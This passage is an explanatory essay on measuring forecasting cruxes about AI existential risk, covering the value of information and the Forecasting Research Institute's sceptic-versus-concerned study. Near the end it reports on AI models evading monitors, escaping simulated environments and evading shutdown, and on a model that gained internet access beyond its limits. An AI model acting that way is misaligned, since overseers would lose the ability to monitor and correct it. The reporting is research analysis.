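| Probability of catastrophe if the crux occurs | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 |
| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 |

A will move 10 points whatever happens. B has a 10% chance of moving up 4.5 points and a 90% chance of moving down 0.5, an average move of 0.9 points, ignoring direction. For both, the upward and downward moves average out to zero. B starts at 1%, and 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% is also 1%.

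Percentage points make a change from 0.1% to 0.2% look trivial, although it doubles the risk, so the institute uses logarithms. Its measure rests on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no event is

KL(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is how much better a forecast of q would score than a forecast of p, on average, if q were right. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Value of information averages the improvement over the two possible answers:

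VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

With logarithms to base 10, this comes to 0.014 for A and 0.0028 for B. The maximum possible gain, from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, is 0.217 for A and 0.024 for B. The crux provides 6.5% of that maximum for A and 11.4% for B. A learns five times as much as B, but B started with less uncertainty and resolves a larger share of it.

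Someone who gives a low probability can't also think a large increase is likely. B, who puts the risk at 1%, can give at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise it to 10%, because 10% of 10% is already 1%. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the more extreme example of a person who puts the risk at one in a million, and who can therefore give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to learning something that would raise it to 0.1%. Comparing each result with its maximum lets us rank questions for such people as well.

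A question about something important can have no value as a crux. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data and code, a sceptic called Eve gave a 15% chance to a combination of costly AI-based cyberattacks and a security breach that killed or injured at least a hundred people. She put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 3% and said it would still be 3% if both happened, so the question's value of information was zero.

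### Mutual information and inconsistent answers

If a person's answers are consistent, the value of information equals the mutual information between the crux and the catastrophe. Mutual information compares how often two events would occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. A gives a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) to both the crux and the catastrophe, but would give only 10% (0.5 × 0.2) if the two were independent. The full formula adds up this comparison for all four combinations of yes and no:

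I(U;C) = Σ P(u,c) log[P(u,c) / (P(u)P(c))]

The formula can mislead when an expert's answers are inconsistent. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an expert who starts at 10%, thinks about a related event, and then gives conditional probabilities that average 13%. The post treats this inconsistency as useful, since thinking about the question changed the expert's mind. But if the expert would say 13% whether or not the event happened, the formula would still give a positive value, even though the expert would learn nothing from waiting for the answer. It is safer to revise the original 10% before calculating.

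Rosenberg and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for the probability of catastrophe only if the crux occurred, then calculating the probability if it didn't. This makes the answers consistent unless the calculated probability is impossible. For example, if someone puts the catastrophe at 1%, the crux at 20% and the catastrophe given the crux at 6%, the crux alone implies a 1.2% risk. That exceeds the 1% total, so the probability of catastrophe without the crux would have to be negative.

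### The value of discrimination

To measure a disagreement, the institute adds what A would gain by switching to B's probability if B is right to what B would gain by switching to A's if A is right:

D(a,b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the disagreement expected after the answer is known:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C]

A and B give the crux different probabilities, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A's odds are 1 and B's are 1/9, so the pooled odds are 1/3, or a probability of 25%. Their disagreement is 0.265 now, and will be 0.212 if the crux occurs and 0.128 if it doesn't. Using the 25% probability to average the last two gives an expected disagreement of 0.149. The value of discrimination is the expected drop of 0.116, or 44% of the original disagreement.

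If the crux occurs, the gap widens from 19 to 24.5 percentage points, yet D falls because A's probability would be only about 5.5 times B's, compared with 20 times now. Which scale is better depends on the purpose. A government that will act only above a 10% risk may care more about the gap in points, while someone trying to understand why B's estimate is so low may care more about the ratio. In this example, the average gap shrinks on both scales, to about 13 percentage points on the first.

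A crux is convergent if its value of discrimination is positive and divergent if it is negative. The arrival of superintelligence is divergent for Ana and Ben, with a value of about −0.16, because they agree now but would disagree sharply afterwards. People who look only for convergent cruxes would miss it, although it is the event most likely to expose their disagreement.

Pooling can also conceal how differently two people view the crux. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice thinks AGI is 99% likely and Bob thinks it is 1% likely. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 60% if AGI arrives. If it doesn't, Alice still says 60%, but Bob says 0.4%. Their current disagreement is 1.28, which would fall to zero with AGI and rise to about 1.53 without it. Their pooled chance of AGI is 50%, so the crux counts as strongly convergent. Alice would agree, since she is almost sure AGI will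 arrive, but Bob's probabilities imply that the disagreement should grow slightly.

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate how much one person expects the other to learn, using the first person's probability for the crux and the second person's updates. In the main example, A thinks the crux is five times as likely as B does, and so expects B to learn about four times as much as B expects to. They suggest that a large difference like this is an opportunity to bet.

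### Double crux

Double crux is a way to look for such questions in conversation, with or without numbers. Each person looks for a crux, which is a belief that would change their mind about the main question if it turned out to be wrong. A double crux is a belief that would do this for both people and on which they disagree. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea of a crux to the writer Duncan Sabien.

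Suppose Ana expects companies to keep using AI systems that have deceived them, and Ben expects companies to withdraw such systems. They have found a double crux if Ana would lower her estimate of the risk after arrival from 50% to 20% on learning she was wrong, and Ben would raise his from 12.5% to 40% on learning he was. They can then look at how companies have responded to past failures instead of arguing about catastrophe. But if Ben would stay near 12.5% because he doubts any AI could overpower humanity, companies' behaviour is a crux only for Ana, and evidence about it won't bring Ben closer to her view.

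People asked what they disagree about may name a topic because it sounds important, even if they agree on it. Reber and colleagues found that language models often do this too. They asked models to predict which questions their own forecasts would disagree on, called cruxes, then compared the answers with actual disagreements in repeated forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 other events. The predicted cruxes matched the actual ones less often than a random shuffle would have. For example, when forecasting whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model predicted that the airline's cash reserves would be a crux. Cash reserves matter to a bankruptcy, but they are a crux only if the forecasts disagree about them.

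Some of the failures on the 15 other events are unsurprising, because the models had to name cruxes without seeing the web searches behind the forecasts. But for the basketball games, they had seen all the scouting reports that the forecasts used. The result may not apply to people, but as a precaution, Ana and Ben could each write out their reasoning before they meet, then look for factual claims on which the two accounts differ.

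A conversation can also be useful without producing agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported that no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar in the last group said the work had shown when each side's intuition held. Ana and Ben might similarly find that companies withdraw deceptive systems only when customers can see the deception.

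### When the methods fail

All these calculations assume that both people can answer the same questions. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes people who reason with different "primitives", or basic concepts. Arjun thinks in terms of institutional competence, so he sees two questions about government responses as nearly the same. Bernice judges each response separately and considers both questions essential. The post proposes that each of them put probabilities on the other's tree, which would show whether they disagree about the probabilities, how much each factor matters, or which factors go together. This takes twice the work, and a person may still have to guess at questions that mean little to them.

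Even within a shared structure, the values of related cruxes don't simply add up. If two questions always have the same answer, answering either one may be useful, but answering the second adds nothing once the first is known. Two questions can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose two rival countries each have an independent 50% chance of building superintelligence, and a catastrophe happens if and only if exactly one of them does. Learning whether one country succeeds leaves the risk at 50%, so each question has zero value alone, but the two answers together determine whether the catastrophe happens.

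McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked forecasters about combinations, such as two events happening while two others don't. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations, and 33 have more than eight billion. Rosenberg and colleagues had 33 candidate cruxes and asked about each one only on its own. Researchers can realistically test combinations only for a short list of questions that they already suspect are related.

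Some premises can't be tested in time, or at all. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and concluded that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions, not morals. Evidence can in principle settle such differences, but a claim about how superintelligence would behave may remain untestable until someone builds it. Carlsmith's final premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is partly a value judgement that no observation could settle.

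Forecasters can use a proxy, such as a test on current models, but even a fairly good proxy loses much of the information. Suppose A can't observe the crux and relies on a test that is right 80% of the time. A positive result would raise A's probability from 20% to 26% instead of 30%, and a negative one would lower it to 14% instead of 10%. The value of information falls by about two-thirds.

Two people may also picture different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. A worried person may imagine a system holding out against powerful governments, while a sceptic imagines a harmless incident that technically counts. Each then says how much a "yes" would change their mind, based on the event they imagined. If the harmless incident happens, the worried person may not change their mind as much as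 they said they would. Before using the formulas, the two should describe a few borderline incidents and agree which would count.

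## What forecasters found when they looked for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute began measuring cruxes after months of argument had failed to bring superforecasters and experts into agreement. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, both groups estimated the chance that AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other dangers would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. The organisers rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments.

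Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 12% and of extinction at 3%, while the median superforecaster put them at 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were more pessimistic about every danger, but the gap was widest for AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. The groups were closer on near-term progress, with experts expecting an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035.

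Some readers blamed the tournament itself. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and couldn't absorb them in a few months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that discussion within the teams had dwindled.

### Eight weeks of argument

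In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It recruited people who disagreed, to find out why they did and whether the disagreement would last. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 were "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom the institute expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group. The institute published the results in 2024, and a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

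The participants estimated the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics began with a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and both had to summarise the other's view and suggest cruxes.

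| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Most of this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

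Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap: poor engagement or understanding, different expectations for the years up to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and different worldviews.

They found moderate evidence that misunderstanding between the camps didn't explain their disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first claim, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares pressed the same point against Carlsmith. The sceptics' own favourite argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong, so they may have understood the other side's premises better than how those premises fitted together.

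The definition of catastrophe wasn't the main source of disagreement either. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the camps' medians were 32% and 1%, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

### What would change their minds

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. The table gives some of the median answers. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other.

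| By 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
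| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| The US requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The question about evaluators was the best crux for narrowing the gap. A version of it ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair called Blake and Yael.

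| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Pooling the two people's odds gives a 22% chance of such a finding, so the expected gap afterwards is about 21.7 points. The best crux in the study would therefore narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by about one point on average, or roughly 5%. The gap narrows only if evaluators find nothing, which makes Yael less worried, and it widens if they do find these abilities.

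The camps also wanted different evidence. The questions most informative to the concerned group were mostly about alignment, such as whether researchers would find a solution that works in principle. The sceptics cared more about whether anyone would develop technology able to kill everyone, and whether an AI would be caught seeking power. Two popular topics, whether US economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require testing, had no value for the median person in either camp.

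For both camps, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers changing their minds, seven said it would make no difference to them. One said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but it means the participants expect to be persuaded by something they can't yet describe.

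These answers are rough. One question asked how two AI-caused disasters, the second much bigger than the first, would affect the risk. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said they would raise it to 37%. After an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of policy news.

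### Agreement over a thousand years

The camps agreed much more about the distant future. The median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The camps also gave similar chances that AI would cause at least one of three outcomes in the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

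| At least one very bad outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% rather than 30% because each row is a separate median. Their risk is also less evenly spread than it looks, since the last period is more than 800 years long. If one person held all these median views, they would imply a hazard rate of about 0.10% a year until 2100, 0.14% in the next century and 0.035% after that. That person would also expect a dangerous period, but with the risk peaking later and at a lower level.

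The agreement partly depends on how broad the list of outcomes is. The concerned group gave a median of 12% to AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics were slightly more pessimistic about a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI, giving it 4% against the concerned group's 2%. So two people who both say "30 or 40%" may be worried about quite different futures.

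The two groups differed most over timing. Participants named the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force determining what happens. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Not everyone thought this displacement would be bad.

The sceptics had to explain why AI that could outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100 would still take another 350 years to become the main force. They expected some important tasks to go on needing people, as happened with self-driving cars, and physical skills to develop more slowly than mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that people would build such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. Many concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need robots,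 since it could act through computers or persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and that AI able to do research would speed up its own progress. Evidence could eventually settle this disagreement about AI and society, though little of that evidence will arrive by 2030.

### Whether worldviews explain the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that much of the dispute comes from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions built from many theoretical steps usually fail. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, as the sceptics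 thought, or that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

Some evidence from the 2022 tournament supports this explanation. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts of a catastrophe that seems unrelated to AI. The third of respondents most worried about AI gave this catastrophe a 0.14% chance by 2100, and the least worried third gave it 0.01%. A general outlook could produce this fourteenfold difference, but so could different habits in writing small probabilities, since some people rarely write anything below 0.1%.

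The essay argues that the experts were probably too pessimistic, because superforecasters who were generally too optimistic would have learned this from their mistakes. Forecasters can learn this way about common events, but they seldom discover their mistakes about very rare ones, and the average question in one large study of superforecasters stayed open for only 214 days.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed the worldview explanation. One argued for checking whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects before calling that trust a worldview. If its members trust them only on AI, they may be defending an idea they are attached to. Another reader thought the difference followed from the positions themselves, because sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past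 has to offer a theory of why it will come. A third accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when people have a good reason for making them, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with strong forecasting records is a bad sign.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from any one question. The institute notes that if a single question could remove most of a large disagreement, the two people would probably disagree less already. Blake and Yael's answers partly show why. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance. Weighted by that probability, Yael's possible later estimates must average to the present one, so Yael should expect no narrowing on average. Only Blake, who thinks the finding less likely, should expect Yael's estimate to fall. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how far they can expect to move.

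But this isn't a general rule, as another example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows. One person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%, so finding out whether it happens would remove almost all of their disagreement. The two camps differ from this pair because their median risks are still 25% and 1% if evaluators find the dangerous abilities. The small effect of each question is therefore weak evidence for the worldview explanation, and the large gap that remains when both camps assume the same fact is better evidence.

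The sceptics could still be moved, since that finding would raise their median tenfold. If a second surprise had the same effect, someone who started at 0.1% would reach about 9%, which is within the concerned group's range. Two such surprises would probably overlap as evidence, though, so nobody knows whether a series of them would close the gap. The sceptics seem to require demonstrations before they change their minds, and to strongly expect that those demonstrations won't come.

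### Better questions from conditional trees

The cruxes might also have been weak because participants had chosen poor questions. In a parallel project from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues looked for better ones by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named an event, usually by 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. Assuming it happened, they named another for around 2050 and a third for around 2070, and gave a new probability of extinction at each step. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram of events that each make the outcome more or less likely.

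Each interview took about an hour, with a prize of $1,000 for anyone whose idea led to one of the best questions. Staff turned the ideas into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptics from the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each answer, which helped staff narrow the list to 13. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, and 11 concerned experts answered three or six apiece. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25% and the experts' was 16.8%.

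For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The table gives the average value of information as a share of the maximum.

| Question | Origin | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.3% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, movement or the internet | Interviews | 3.6% |
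| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.7% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | Interviews | 1.6% |
| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.4% |
| A project to align superintelligence succeeds | Forecasting sites | 0.3% |
| AI passes a strict Turing test | Forecasting sites | 0.3% |

Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but with so few forecasters that result could have been chance. A larger share of the interview questions were about concrete harm (20%, compared with 7% on the sites), and a smaller share were about how fast AI will advance.

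The popular questions were easy to beat because the sites choose questions that people enjoy forecasting and don't try to find cruxes. The ratings also depend heavily on individual respondents. The question about people losing access to money or votes ranked first among 2030 questions for both camps, but much of its score came from one person's very strong reaction, and for every question at least one respondent would have learned little or nothing. Ratings from the quick first round didn't predict later ratings well. As a check, staff had included one question chosen at random from the bottom half, and the experts ranked it second among those with a 2030 deadline.

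The project found better questions than the popular ones, but none that would settle the dispute. Even the best question left about 94% of the average superforecaster's uncertainty unresolved. The two best questions both describe visible harm, which fits the sceptics' demand for demonstrations.

### The cruxes at the end of 2026

Most of the questions have a deadline in 2030, but at least one may already have been answered. Its list of famous mathematical problems included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The question resolves "yes" if the panel named in the rules agrees that AI supplied the key pieces of the proof. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, which would earn them Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.81, both bad (higher is worse). The median answers also implied that a "yes"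 should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk, so the proof has done almost nothing to settle the argument.

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament have a clearly better record so far. The experts came closer on the Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, five years earlier than the experts had forecast and ten years earlier than the superforecasters had. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, in the online reference You On AI Field Guide, describes a follow-up from September 2025 which found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to the results AI achieved on a set of benchmarks.

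The strongest crux is whether an evaluator such as METR will conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown, in real conditions or a close simulation. Some recent findings point that way. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models, when told to escape from weak simulated environments, more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. This falls well short of a "yes", because the environments were weak and the models were following instructions. In November, METR warned that some capabilities were becoming harder to measure. If that continues, a "no" in 2030 would be less reassuring than participants assumed in 2023, because the tests might simply have missed the abilities.

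Another crux, now hard to judge, is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for example by getting around limits on its activities. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days from September 20, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. A worried reader might count this, while a sceptic could reply that a pause doesn't disable a model and that limited internet access isn't power. The concerned group had forecast a 30% chance that developers would take such action, and the sceptics 5%, so whether the pause counts affects which group's forecast looks better.

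The two groups' near-term forecasts differed most on whether the US government would require testing before release. The concerned group put the probability at 80% and the sceptics at 10%. By early December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals that included federal evaluations, but none had become law. If there is still no requirement in 2030, the concerned group will get a Brier score of 0.64 and the sceptics 0.01. If there is one, the scores will be 0.04 and 0.81. The result could determine which group forecast better overall, although neither thought it had any bearing on extinction.

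Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers in the second crux, has become more pessimistic in his public statements since 2023. Unless he reverses, three of the other four would have to halve their long-run estimates for that question to resolve "yes". A "no" would widen the gap, because the concerned group would become more worried and the sceptics would ignore it. Surveys show no sign of a general rise in long-run estimates. LEAP's median expert in 2026 gave 5% to an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for AI experts in 2022, but these were different people, so the figures can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Finding that out would require asking the same 22 participants again.

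The scores will be useful but uneven evidence about the camps' near-term judgement. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities by 2030, the result will favour the concerned group's 25% over the sceptics' 1% by a factor of 25, but if they don't, it will favour the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.3. Either result will be much weaker evidence about which camp is right about 2100, because their long-run estimates differ greatly either way.
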